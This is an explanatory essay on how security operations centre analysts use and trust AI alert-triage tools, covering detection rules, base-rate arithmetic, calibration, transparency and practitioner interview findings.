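# Security analysts and AI tools: trust, transparency and the role of expert knowledge

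## How a security team works and where AI enters

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computer systems for signs of attack and responds to them. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the US not-for-profit research company MITRE, there are thousands of SOCs and no two are organised in exactly the same way. Detection software gives them far more alerts (warnings of a possible attack) than people can investigate, and most alerts have harmless causes. Teams therefore use software to help decide which alerts deserve a person's time, and that software now includes statistical models and assistants built on large language models. The people using these tools are still responsible for the decision. Whether they believe the tools or act on them, and whether they should, depends on details of the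 work that outsiders rarely see.

### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. a person or program tries to log in to a company's file server from another machine, fails five times and then succeeds. Over the next half hour, the server sends 40 gigabytes to an address outside the company.

The server records every login attempt. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, calls any observable occurrence of this sort an event. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security policy. A SOC spends much of its day deciding whether some events amount to an incident. The records go to a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores logs from many machines, searches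 them and raises alerts.

The pattern that raises this alert can be very short. One example is *Multiple Logon Failure Followed by Logon Success*, a rule that the SIEM vendor Elastic publishes in full. Version 113 matches five failed network logins followed by a successful one, on the same computer and from the same source address, all within five seconds. It excludes a few failure codes that usually come from misconfiguration. The failures and the success need not involve the same account, since attackers often try one common password on many users. The rule does not check for the large transfer, so somebody has to find that separately.

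Even this rule reflects choices that other people would make differently. MITRE's *Brute Force Authentication Failures with Multi-Platform Log Correlation* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers the same pattern but suggests a threshold of ten to fifteen failures over five to ten minutes. Elastic's rule does not fire if an attacker guesses once every two seconds, because there are never six attempts within five seconds. An attacker who guesses correctly on the sixth attempt stays below MITRE's suggested threshold.

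The alert goes to a tier-1 analyst, often a junior one, for triage, where the analyst first decides whether to close it or investigate further. Elastic's checklist covers why the logins failed, whether they came from the internet or from inside, whether other alerts involved the same user or machine in the past 48 hours, and whether a scheduled task uses the account. If the activity still looks suspicious, the analyst should ask the account's owner. The harmless causes Elastic lists include obsolete credentials and a service account (one that a program uses) whose password has expired. To work through the list, the analyst moves between the SIEM, an inventory of the company's machines, reports on known attackers, and an endpoint detection and response tool (EDR), which records what happens on individual computers.

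Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that wrongly closing an alert lets the attack continue, since a closed alert may get no further review, while escalating one needlessly takes up the attention of more senior staff. Each organisation decides how serious a case must look before it is escalated. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of SOC work, treats the share of escalated cases as an adjustable number because NIST prescribes no thresholds.

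If the alert moves up, a tier-2 analyst or incident responder has to establish what happened. NIST asks responders to determine the sequence of events and the root cause, and to search machines that nobody yet suspects, because a superficial search can leave an intruder active elsewhere. In this case the responder would want to know where else the account logged in that night and what the forty gigabytes contained.

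Containment means stopping the intrusion from spreading. Elastic recommends isolating the source machine, resetting the passwords of compromised accounts and restricting remote access. If the alert was false, these steps disrupt work needlessly. Isolating a server may stop the payroll run, for example. NIST therefore wants a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and notes that decisions about critical services may belong to the organisation's leadership. It accepts automatic containment in some cases, but wants responders to be able to choose and carry out measures manually as well.

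Tier-3 analysts, the most experienced, handle major incidents and search for intruders who have not triggered an alert. This structure varies. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes four tiers, and in a small business, security may be only part of someone's job.

### Rules, classifiers and assistants

AI can enter this sequence before or after an alert is raised. Some models examine raw activity and raise their own alerts. Others filter, rank, group or annotate existing alerts, which Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) call alert screening in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*.

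| Tool | What it takes in | What it gives out | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detection | Log records | An alert that names the matching rule | Anyone with access who can write rules, by editing the text |
| Classifier | Numbers and categories that describe an activity or an alert | A label, usually with a score | Whoever holds the training data and can retrain it; sometimes the SOC can move the threshold |
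| Language-model assistant | An alert or a question, its instructions, and the results of its searches | An answer, a recommendation or a draft report, in prose | Its developer, through the instructions, tools and model version; the model's supplier, through updates |

In practice, rules and classifiers differ in how engineers correct their mistakes. One security engineer interviewed for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, by Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, said that a rule's author can always add another clause, whereas correcting a classifier means collecting many examples of the troublesome case and retraining it. If a backup program keeps setting off the login rule, an engineer can exclude the backup account in one line. Everyone can then see the exclusion and the gap it leaves, since an intruder who steals that account will no longer trigger the rule. Retraining a classifier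 on harmless backup logins may create a similar gap, but there would be no line of text showing it.

Unlike the other tools, assistants can search for evidence. Each agent that Tsegai and colleagues tested receives one alert, chooses its own searches of the SIEM, and returns a decision to close or escalate. The researchers see language models as appealing for this work because they give a written rationale that an analyst can inspect and override. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that splits the work among several agents, which query the SIEM and the company's records of identities and machines. If any line of inquiry ends in escalation, the alert goes to a person. The assistant in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of one SOC, only gathers evidence and drafts the report, leaving the decision to the analyst.

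Knowing which language model such an assistant uses does little to predict how well it will perform. Tsegai and colleagues tested six designs that used the same model, had the same access to evidence and handled the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The designs differed in how they organised the searching and the checking of conclusions, and the share of attack alerts they wrongly closed ranged from 3.1% to 70.2%. The 3.1% probably overstates how well the best design would do elsewhere, because the researchers devised it after studying how the other five failed on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two rules about web-server errors. That design also sent more alerts to analysts (18.4%, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the others). But even the other five, which the researchers took from earlier work, ranged from 40.4% to 70.2%. A team that buys an assistant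 therefore depends on its developer's decisions about instructions and procedure, which the team usually cannot see.

### Who the experts are and what they know

Five jobs come up repeatedly. The triage analyst makes the first decision on an alert, the incident responder investigates and contains, and the threat hunter looks for attacks that raised no alert. The detection engineer writes and tunes the rules. Somebody also maintains each model, and may work for a vendor and never meet the analysts. In small teams one person does several of these jobs. The detection engineer rarely maintains the models too, and interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest this is because adapting a model to a particular company takes expertise in both security and machine learning, and few people have both.

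"Subject-matter expert" covers anyone in this group with working knowledge of attacks, of the systems they defend, or both. *I know my network*, an early field study of intrusion detection by Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, distinguishes expertise common to the trade from situated expertise, which is specific to a particular network. MITRE similarly advises SOCs to study both threats and their own organisation's mission, machines and users.

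Knowledge of attacks applies equally well at different organizations, such as a hospital and a bank. At either one, an analyst who sees one failed login on each of five accounts, all from the same address, will suspect password spraying, in which an attacker tries a single likely password on many accounts to avoid locking any of them.

Analysts rely on local knowledge, which applies only to their own organisation. Suppose that forty gigabytes leave a file server overnight, and that this is the nightly backup on its way to a storage provider. The backup logs in under a service account whose password expired at midnight, and an administrator renewed it at ten past two. Nothing in the login records distinguishes this from a theft. Local knowledge can also give an analyst reason for alarm. One who knows that the backup runs at eleven and never exceeds five gigabytes might be suspicious of activity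 that an outsider would assume is routine maintenance. What counts as local also depends on the tool, since an assistant with access to the administrators' maintenance tickets could find out about the password renewal.

Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), who worked with a commercial SOC, describe tier-1 analysis as relying mainly on tacit knowledge and varying greatly between analysts. This complicates training or testing a model on analysts' past decisions as though they were the right answers.

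### Believing a tool and acting on it

Trust is a person's belief that a tool will serve them well in a situation where its failure could harm them. Reliance is acting on the tool's output, whatever one believes about it. An analyst in a SOC can easily rely on a tool without trusting it, or the reverse, though people often use the words interchangeably.

In a hypothetical case, an assistant recommends closing the login alert on the grounds that a service password had expired. Ana believes it and closes the alert. Ben has doubts, but sixty more alerts are waiting, so he closes it too. Carla also believes the assistant, but her team's procedure for this server requires a call to the account's owner, who tells her that the password had not expired. Ben therefore relied on the assistant without trusting it, while Carla trusted it but followed the procedure instead of relying on it. A questionnaire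 about trust would group Ana with Carla, even though the ticket records would group her with Ben because both closed the alert.

Calibrated reliance means following a tool where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong. More scepticism does not automatically help an analyst tell these cases apart. Suppose an assistant recommends either closing or escalating each of 100 alerts, and is right on 90. An analyst who always follows it is also right on 90. An analyst who overrules it on ten alerts chosen at random will, on average, reverse nine correct recommendations and one wrong one, and so be right on 82. To do better than 90, she must overrule it mostly on the ten wrong recommendations, which requires some sign of which those are.

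Analysts can trust an AI tool too much or too little. In *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) worry that a tier-1 analyst may trust an authoritative-looking explanation without question while only half understanding it, and that a tier-3 expert may ignore good advice because the explanation seems simplistic.

### What transparency can mean

Transparency is the usual proposal for providing such a sign, but the word covers at least three different practices, and a tool can offer any one without the others.

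A tool can show the evidence behind a claim. If the assistant says that a password expired at midnight and links to the record of the expiry, the analyst can open the record and check. A claim's verifiability is how easily she can check it without redoing the work. But genuine evidence can fail to support the conclusion. An empty search result, for example, is easy to verify but shows only that one search found nothing. In Tsegai and colleagues' study, four of the five ordinary agent designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts when their searches returned no records.

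A tool can explain a single output. For classifiers, this often means feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a log line recording a failed password for a non-existent user called "admin" from the address 192.168.3.45. SHAP, a common attribution method, would give large shares to the words "invalid user", to "admin" and to the address. This tells the analyst what moved the score, but not whose machine has that address (a kind that organisations use internally) or whether a colleague was merely careless, which she needs to know to close the alert.

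The tool's developers can also disclose their modelling choices: the training data, labels, features and threshold, or for an assistant, its instructions, tools and model version. This information applies to every output. For example, if a team runs overnight backups and learns that a classifier was trained only on data from companies that don't, it can expect false alarms about those backups before the first alert arrives. Elastic comes close to full disclosure for its login rule, publishing the query, the exclusions and a list of known harmless causes, but it gives no reason for choosing five failures or five seconds.

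### What each kind of evidence can answer

Different kinds of research on whether AI tools help analysts answer different questions. Researchers can use theory, here mostly arithmetic about rare events, to estimate how a tool of a given accuracy would affect an analyst's queue before anyone installs it. Interviews and surveys show what practitioners want and why they say they distrust a tool. They are weaker evidence of behaviour, because an analyst can sincerely ask for explanations and then never open one during a shift.

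Audits examine how people built a model and whether its reported accuracy is credible. Tests on recorded data measure how often a system is right about past alerts, usually with no analyst involved. Researchers need controlled experiments to find out whether a recommendation or an explanation changes decisions and whether it improves them. In these experiments, they know the right answer and vary what participants see, but the task is artificial. Observed deployments have the real task and time pressure, but often nobody knows whether analysts were right to close the alerts they closed. Incident reports show how people handled warnings when the harm was real, but the sample is biased because people rarely write reports about alerts that a team was right to ignore.

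Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies of alert screening by where their evidence was gathered, and only a small subset had evidence from production or the field.

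## Why an accurate model can still earn distrust

One cause of distrust is that malicious events are rare, so even an accurate model, however it works inside, can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 99 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the alerts analysts receive are real.

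A detector that screens a million events, 100 of them attacks, could catch every attack, raise 1,000 false alerts and still classify 99.9% of events correctly. That accuracy means little, because software that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly. Ten of every eleven alerts the analyst opens are false, and she never sees the 998,900 harmless events that the detector correctly left alone.

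### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to security. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a positive test by the accuracy of the test while forgetting how rare the condition is. Bayes' rule corrects for it. If π is the base rate (the share of events that are malicious), TPR the share of malicious events that the detector flags and FPR the share of harmless events that it flags, then

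$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A detector that caught both but had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would also raise one false alarm a day, so only two alarms in three would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false-positive rate limits a detector far more than its ability to recognise attacks. The same is true in the million-event example, where raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% increases the share of real alerts from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate tenfold increases it to about 50%.

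The formula also explains why a tool can do well in a vendor's test and badly in a SOC. The detector below stays the same, and only the base rate changes.

| Share of events that are malicious | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% (the example) | 9% |
| 0.001% | 1% |

Test data often resemble the top of this table more than the bottom. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) concerns attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic. On one of its test sets, where a third of the records were attacks, a neural network caught 99.8% of them and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the harmless records, so about 99% of its alerts were real. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the formula gives a share of under 2%. At the 340 traffic flows a second that the researchers measured on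 their testbed, the network would raise nearly two false alerts a second.

Measurements from working SOCs are scarce. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. Because that percentage is a share of alerts rather than raw events, a model that triages the alerts would face the base-rate problem again.

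That tiny share makes the attacks look harder to find than they were, because alerts come in clusters. The centre suffered eleven successful attacks in the period, averaging roughly a thousand alerts each. In one, an intruder who got in through a misconfigured database made 1,069 login attempts against outside web servers, and each produced an alert. An analyst who followed up any one of those alerts could have found the intrusion. Axelsson allowed for clustering by assuming that an intrusion touches ten log records and counting the ten as one event. He admitted that this choice of unit was a weak point.

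*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how maintainers suppress false positives, slightly overstates its case in describing the problem as structural rather than a matter of rule quality, since quality determines the false-positive rate. A detector can also be used where the base rate of attacks is higher. Microsoft's detection agent, for example, looks for missed activity within security incidents, where attacks are presumably much more common than in raw logs. It was right in 80.1% of the 1,088 alerts that customers graded, according to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026).

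### When a detector that is usually wrong is worth keeping

Whether a team should switch off a detector that is wrong ten times out of eleven depends on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks each cause.

Let one investigation cost one unit, and let a missed attack cost 500. Closing an alert that has a 9% chance of being real then carries an expected cost of 0.09 × 500, or 45 units, against one unit for investigating it. Investigation pays whenever the probability of an attack times 500 exceeds one, which means above a probability of 0.2%. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, give the threshold as

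$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where C_FP is the cost of escalating a harmless alert and C_FN the cost of closing a malicious one. With these figures it comes to 1/501, which is practically the same. (The small difference arises because their formula charges nothing for investigating an alert that turns out to be real.)

An analyst can thus be right to open an alert that she has good reason to think is false. In the terms of the previous section, she relies on the detector to decide where to look, without believing that each alert is real. Axelsson doubted that people could keep doing this. He expected operators to start ignoring alarms even if half were genuine, but he based this on studies of factories and power stations because nobody had yet run the experiment in security.

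The ratio of 500 has to be an average over all malicious events, and most of those might have failed even if no one had intervened. If only one in a hundred would have done damage, that damage must cost as much as 50,000 investigations to justify the same threshold.

Staffing is the bigger difficulty. At 20 minutes each, 1,099 alerts take about 366 hours, or the full shifts of 46 analysts. Ten analysts can open 240 in a shift. If they choose at random, they will find about 22 of the 99 real ones. When there are more alerts than the team can open, opening one means leaving another unopened. Knowing that each is worth investigating on its own no longer helps much, and the team needs some way to tell the alerts apart. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is too expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

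Many models attach a score to each alert, but these scores often don't meet this need because the cost threshold applies to probabilities, and a score is often not one. When scores are calibrated, about 30% of the alerts scored 0.3, for example, turn out to be real. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore calibrate the scores of two classifiers before applying their threshold. They report that the calibrated version misses fewer attacks than a rule that escalates only alerts with a raw score above 0.7. However, they assumed a missed attack to be ten times as costly as a false alarm, which puts their threshold at 9%, so a rule with a cutoff of 0.7 was almost bound to miss more. They also simulated the analysts' decisions with fixed rules, so the result cannot show how people would respond to the scores.

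Even careful calibration holds only where the base rate matches that of the calibration data. Suppose a vendor calibrates the example detector on data that are half malicious. Each alert will then be labelled "99.9% likely malicious", which is correct for the vendor's data. At the company, however, ten in eleven of these alerts are false. An analyst who has closed a few hundred of them has good reason to disbelieve the 99.9% figure.

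### What an expert's evidence adds

Bayes' rule can also show what an analyst contributes, most simply when it is written in odds. The odds that an alert is real are 99 to 1,000 before she looks at it. Each piece of evidence she finds multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence appears in attacks as in harmless cases.

In the login alert from the previous section, a service account failed to log in five times and then succeeded. The analyst finds an administrator's ticket, timed at ten past two, for renewing that account's password. If such a ticket turns up for half of the harmless alerts of this kind and, by coincidence, for one attack in 200, it is 100 times more likely when the alert is harmless. The odds of an attack therefore fall to 99 to 100,000, and the probability falls from 9% to about 0.1%. This is below the 0.2% threshold, so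 she can close the alert.

Now suppose there is no ticket, and the account's owner is certain that no job should have run that night. If an answer like that is 20 times more likely in an attack than in a false alarm, the odds that the same alert is a real attack rise to 1,980 to 1,000, a probability of about 66%.

An analyst needs fairly strong evidence to justify closing an alert. To lower the probability of a malicious cause from 9% to below 0.2%, the evidence must be about 50 times more likely under a harmless cause than under a malicious one. A vague feeling that the activity looks like the backup might be worth a factor of ten, which leaves the probability at about 1%, still five times too high.

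All of this assumes that the analyst's evidence is independent of the model's among attacks, and also among harmless events. For instance, the password ticket should be about as common among harmless events that the model flags as among those it doesn't. If the model already uses the hour and size of a transfer, an analyst learns nothing new from noticing that forty gigabytes left at two in the morning. If she treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds of an attack by 20, she will put the probability at 66% when it is still 9%.

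Analysts can easily mistake an explanation of the model's output for confirmation of the alert. A feature attribution that gives most of the score to the hour and the volume, for example, repeats part of what went into the alert. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves a general version of this point. It defines an explanation as anything computed from the model's inputs and its prediction. An ideal reasoner who already has both, and knows how they relate to the truth, cannot make better decisions on average with the explanation than without it, because she could have worked it out herself.

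Analysts reason imperfectly and have rarely read every input. An attribution may draw an analyst's attention to an address she had overlooked, and looking up whose machine it is gives her new evidence. Guo and colleagues accept that explanations can help in this way, and they reanalysed two earlier experiments to see when. In one, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words behind the model's prediction raised their accuracy by ten percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by seven, and the margins of error overlapped, so the content of the explanation may have accounted for little of the gain. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed almost nothing. The researchers attribute the difference to people being poor at spotting deception unaided, which left them more to gain.

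They also dispute Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps a decision only if it lets people verify the recommendation. A notice that a model is often wrong about backup servers does not let an analyst verify its recommendation about tonight's alert, but it might lead her to give more weight to the ticket she has found and so decide better.

A team could test whether its experts have evidence that a model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) proposes a statistical method for this, using doctors and a medical risk score as the example. In a SOC, the team would take alerts with matching recorded features and check whether the analysts' verdicts still correlate with which ones turned out to be attacks. If they do, the analysts are using information that no algorithm could extract from those features. The test requires enough known attacks, so the supercomputing centre, with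 only eleven in four years, could hardly run it.

Some indirect evidence supports the value of local knowledge. For example, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a simulation by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez in which knowing the particular network improved accuracy more than general expertise did. But models can also combine evidence. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) trained a model to combine many weak alert signals in a company of more than 50,000 employees, and report that it found all 592 attacks in their data with two false positives. An analyst keeps her advantage only while she knows things that are not in the model's inputs.

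### Unusual, malicious and worth acting on

The calculations so far have assumed that detectors classify activity as malicious or harmless, but many classify it as normal or unusual. An anomaly detector learns what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it, to try to catch attacks that nobody has seen before. If a file server has never sent more than five gigabytes in a night, the detector will flag a forty-gigabyte transfer. The detector is right that the transfer is unusual, but the cause could be theft or a change of backup provider.

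In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that researchers kept building systems that could report a deviation from normal but left operators to work out what it meant. They called this problem the semantic gap. What counts as an attack depends partly on an organisation's own policy, which can't be read from the traffic. A transfer that is routine at a research institute might be grounds for dismissal at a bank. Sommer and Paxson also argued that machine learning is poorly suited to detecting anomalies, because it is better at recognising activity similar to its training data than at finding activity unlike it.

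Malicious activity can also look normal. An intruder who copies 200 megabytes a night from that server stays well within the normal range and does not trigger the detector. Axelsson also noted that an attacker might gradually train such a system to classify his activity as normal.

More accurate anomaly detection would not solve the problem, since even a perfect detector of unusual events would flag every new backup arrangement. The problem also occurs outside machine learning. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of hand-written network rules, found that rules cause significantly more work for analysts when they detect a proxy for an attack instead of the attack itself, or when they don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

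An alert that correctly matches its rule may still not be worth an analyst's time. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners at seven SOCs, who attributed most of their false positives to what the researchers call benign triggers, alerts that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation in that organisation. For instance, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the company knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues classed 49% of alerts as benign triggers and at least another 27% as genuine attack attempts that did no harm.

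An alert can therefore be accurate about the event but useless to the analyst. A vendor and a SOC can also honestly report very different error rates for the same tool, since the vendor may count the Java alert as a success. Yang and colleagues point out that this also makes training data less clear, because they know of no public benchmark that labels failed attempts and benign triggers as anything other than malicious or benign traffic.

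### Opacity and track records

None of these reasons for doubt depends on whether anyone can see inside the model. Yet practitioners often put their objection in terms of black boxes. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. An analyst should act on an alert only as far as she has grounds for thinking it correct.
2. With an opaque model, she cannot see how it arrived at the alert.
3. Unless she can see how a model arrived at an alert, she has no grounds for thinking it correct.
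4. So she should not act on an opaque model's alerts.

The first premise should account for the stakes of each action. An analyst needs little evidence to open an alert, as the 0.2% threshold shows, but much more to disconnect a payroll server. The second premise is true of many commercial products. The third is false. Most drivers could not explain how their fuel gauge works, but they rely on it because it has been right before. Analysts behave in much the same way. Alahmadi and colleagues found that they start checking an alert with the tools they consider reliable. In the million-event example, the detector's record of being right 9% of the time, together with the stakes, is enough to justify opening its alerts without knowing how it works.

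This reply is sound where the record is known, but a SOC learns about false alerts much faster than about misses. With a thousand false alerts a day, the team has a good estimate of how often the detector is wrong by the end of the first shift. Misses take far longer to measure because few successful attacks are known. The supercomputing centre had eleven in four years, and the network alerts could not have revealed four of them. Even if a new detector had caught all eleven, its true detection rate could still be as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. A team therefore knows a detector's false positives long before it can judge how useful the detector is, and this alone would tend to make analysts think worse of it than it deserves.

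A team needs a long record to learn which kinds of alert it can ignore. Suppose it has checked 400 alerts about the backup server and found every one harmless. The true share of attacks among such alerts could still be about 0.75%, nearly four times the cost threshold of 0.2%. The team would need about 1,500 harmless alerts in a row to bring the upper limit down to that threshold. For most kinds of alert, it will have to rely on what it knows about its own systems, such as the backup schedule, long before it has that many.

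A model's past accuracy also may not predict its future accuracy, because attackers change their methods to avoid detection. Axelsson reviewed tests sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA and reported that detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the systems. The company's own activity changes too, and part of the old record stops applying whenever a vendor retrains the model.

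Premise three can therefore be repaired by narrowing it. An analyst can rely on an opaque model while conditions stay close to those in which it proved accurate. To judge when conditions have moved too far from those, she needs to know something about how people built the model, such as what its training data covered.

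## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Security staff asked what puts them off machine learning mention false alarms at least as often as opaque models. Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners for about an hour each in 2021 and 2022. Ten said that a tool's accuracy affected whether they chose it, and ten said the same of its usability, which included understanding its output. Seventeen saw some weakness in the accuracy of machine-learning tools, and 13 found such tools hard to use. One manager said that customers who find a tool's false positives annoying discard it immediately. Only two of the 18 were analysts, while seven were managers and most of the rest built or studied tools, so the interviews are better evidence of why organisations buy and drop tools than of what happens during triage.

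Participants would discard a tool for too many false positives but not for too many missed attacks, partly because they expected another tool to catch what the first one missed. A simpler reason may be that, as noted earlier, teams rarely learn of their misses. A survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues fits this explanation. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools often raise false positives and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often miss attacks, six disagreed and nine took neither side.

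The "99%" in that study's title comes from a single interview, in which a lead analyst at a British company that monitors other firms' networks said that 99% of its alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. The researchers concluded that this figure mostly counts benign triggers, such as the outdated-Java alerts described earlier, so it does not measure how often the detection software is wrong. Estimates from the survey varied widely. One respondent said that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another said that 50 in 200 were, so the false shares were 99% and 75%. The two could be using equally good tools on networks with different base rates of real threats, or counting different things as false.

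### Rules can be black boxes too

Only two of the 20 people in that survey used tools based on machine learning. When the interviewees complained about black boxes, they mostly meant commercial intrusion detection systems whose vendors keep the detection logic secret. An incident responder in Bulgaria said that alarms from these systems often came with one sentence of description and no way to see what had triggered them. The responder did not have much respect for these alarms, but did respect ones that combined evidence from several sources. Other analysts found the rules behind such combined alarms effective because they had designed the rules themselves.

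Mink and colleagues heard something similar about rules written by coworkers. One manager said that people puzzled by an alert look for whoever wrote the rule to ask what it means. One participant checks an inherited rule much as they would a model, by running it on old data and looking for false positives. Still, only two participants described usability problems with rule-based tools, compared with 13 for machine learning. Seven called rule-based tools usable, and four said the same of machine learning.

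A SOC that replaces a classifier with a vendor's secret rules may therefore gain very little transparency. Analysts seem to benefit from being able to read a rule and to ask someone who knows why it was written that way. They can read Elastic's published login rule, but they have no such person to ask about it.

### Checking the model and understanding the event

Ten participants in Mink and colleagues' study wanted explanations in order to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them in order to understand the attack. The researchers described four kinds of explanation to participants: the features that most influenced the verdict, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the parts of a file's or address's history that counted against it.

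| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had met it in a tool | Would use it to check the model | Would use it to understand the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 | 7 | 5 (together with history) |
| Confidence score | 14 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Similar past cases | 16 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Highlighted history | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5 (together with features) |

Nearly everybody expected these explanations to help, but for three of the four kinds, no more than four people had come across one in a tool (second and third columns), so their opinions were mostly based on descriptions.

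No participant expected a confidence score to help with understanding an event, since "90% malicious" doesn't show who did what. Participants disagreed about using the scores to check the model. One manager liked the idea of a policy of having a person investigate whenever the model is less than 70% certain. A researcher said that a figure like 72% makes security people nervous because they want a tool to be either right or wrong. The nervousness has some basis. If the manager's policy also covered harmless verdicts, nobody would look at an alert that the model was 75% sure was harmless. Even if the score were calibrated, that alert would have a 25% chance of being an attack, over a hundred times the 0.2% at which investigating was worthwhile in the earlier example.

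In *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov tested real feature attributions with ten people who worked in one SOC or supported it. Each participant saw two versions of an alert about a network scan, in which an attacker probes a machine to find out which services it runs. One version came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network and was shown first without an explanation, then with attributions from SHAP and from LIME. (LIME makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to the results.) For each method, participants got the three highest-scoring features and a short text about what they might mean.

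Participants expected both kinds of alert to take equally long to analyze. They thought the attributions offered new insight, but not enough to base a decision on. One said the methods brought up values he or she would never have thought to check. The top feature, for example, was a protocol value meaning that nothing follows the IPv6 header of a packet. An analyst might learn from this either what a scan looks like or a quirk of the public dataset on which the researchers trained the network, and can't tell which from the attribution.

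The researchers had planned to hide the model's workings and translate its output into terms that analysts already use. They were surprised that many participants wanted to know more about the model than SHAP and LIME could show. Participants also considered a model's past performance and its supplier's reputation relevant. Analysts need this kind of information about the tool as a whole to judge whether an old track record still applies.

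### Context and next steps

Rastogi and colleagues interviewed 24 SOC staff with one to seven years of experience, nine in tier 1, eleven in tier 2 and four in tier 3. They also collected 248 survey responses but published no counts from them, so the findings rest on the interviews. The analysts wanted to see signs of attack, such as where a suspicious email came from, and a recommended next step. Several said they would skip long explanations during triage, and participants rarely mentioned using detailed feature scores in live work.

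Practitioners also wanted context. One said a 92% confidence score would mean more if the tool showed how the model had arrived at it, such as the logs or past incidents behind it. Another complained that a popular detection product lacked information about the organisation it was protecting. Others wanted tools to connect related alerts, because an analyst has to work out whether a phishing email and a later change in a user's privileges belong to the same attack.

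The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they asked participants different questions. Eriksson and Grov asked experienced people, most of them with master's degrees, to discuss an unfamiliar kind of alert without time pressure. Rastogi and colleagues asked what people look at first when an alert comes in. Even in the second study, senior staff wanted a record of which model had produced an explanation and what data that model was trained on, since their reports may go to executives or lawyers. An analyst who must decide quickly about one file server mainly needs to know whose server it is, while a team deciding whether to install the detector has more use for information about its training data.

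Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties of a good alarm from their interviews. It should be reliable, which means, among other things, not depending on details attackers change every week, such as internet addresses. It should be explainable, so that analysts can see why it fired. It should be analytical, helping them answer the questions they ask when they investigate, and contextual, reflecting the organisation's systems and business. It should also be transferable, so that each organisation can adapt it.

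One of their interviewees described false alarms caused by a lack of context. A customer of his company sold a product, apparently a folding side table, whose name contained the words "drop table". That is also a database command that attackers try to inject into websites, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't switch off the rule because they would then miss real attacks of that kind. Anyone who knows what the shop sells can close the alarm in seconds. Feature attribution would help little here, because it would highlight the words "drop table", which the analyst already knows triggered the alarm.

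Knowledge of this sort often has nothing to do with computers. An analyst at another SOC described being caught out by a customer's network going quiet on Fridays, until the team took the customer's working week into account. In a third case, a team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before discovering that the customer had just bought that company. In both cases, the team needed facts about the customer that information about the detector would not have provided.

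### How much detail analysts want

If analysts want some explanation but skip long ones, there should be a best amount. Rastogi and colleagues propose that trust is low when a tool gives no reasons, rises with moderate detail, and falls again when there is so much detail that it confuses people. They expect the peak to differ by role, with threat hunters wanting more detail than tier-1 analysts.

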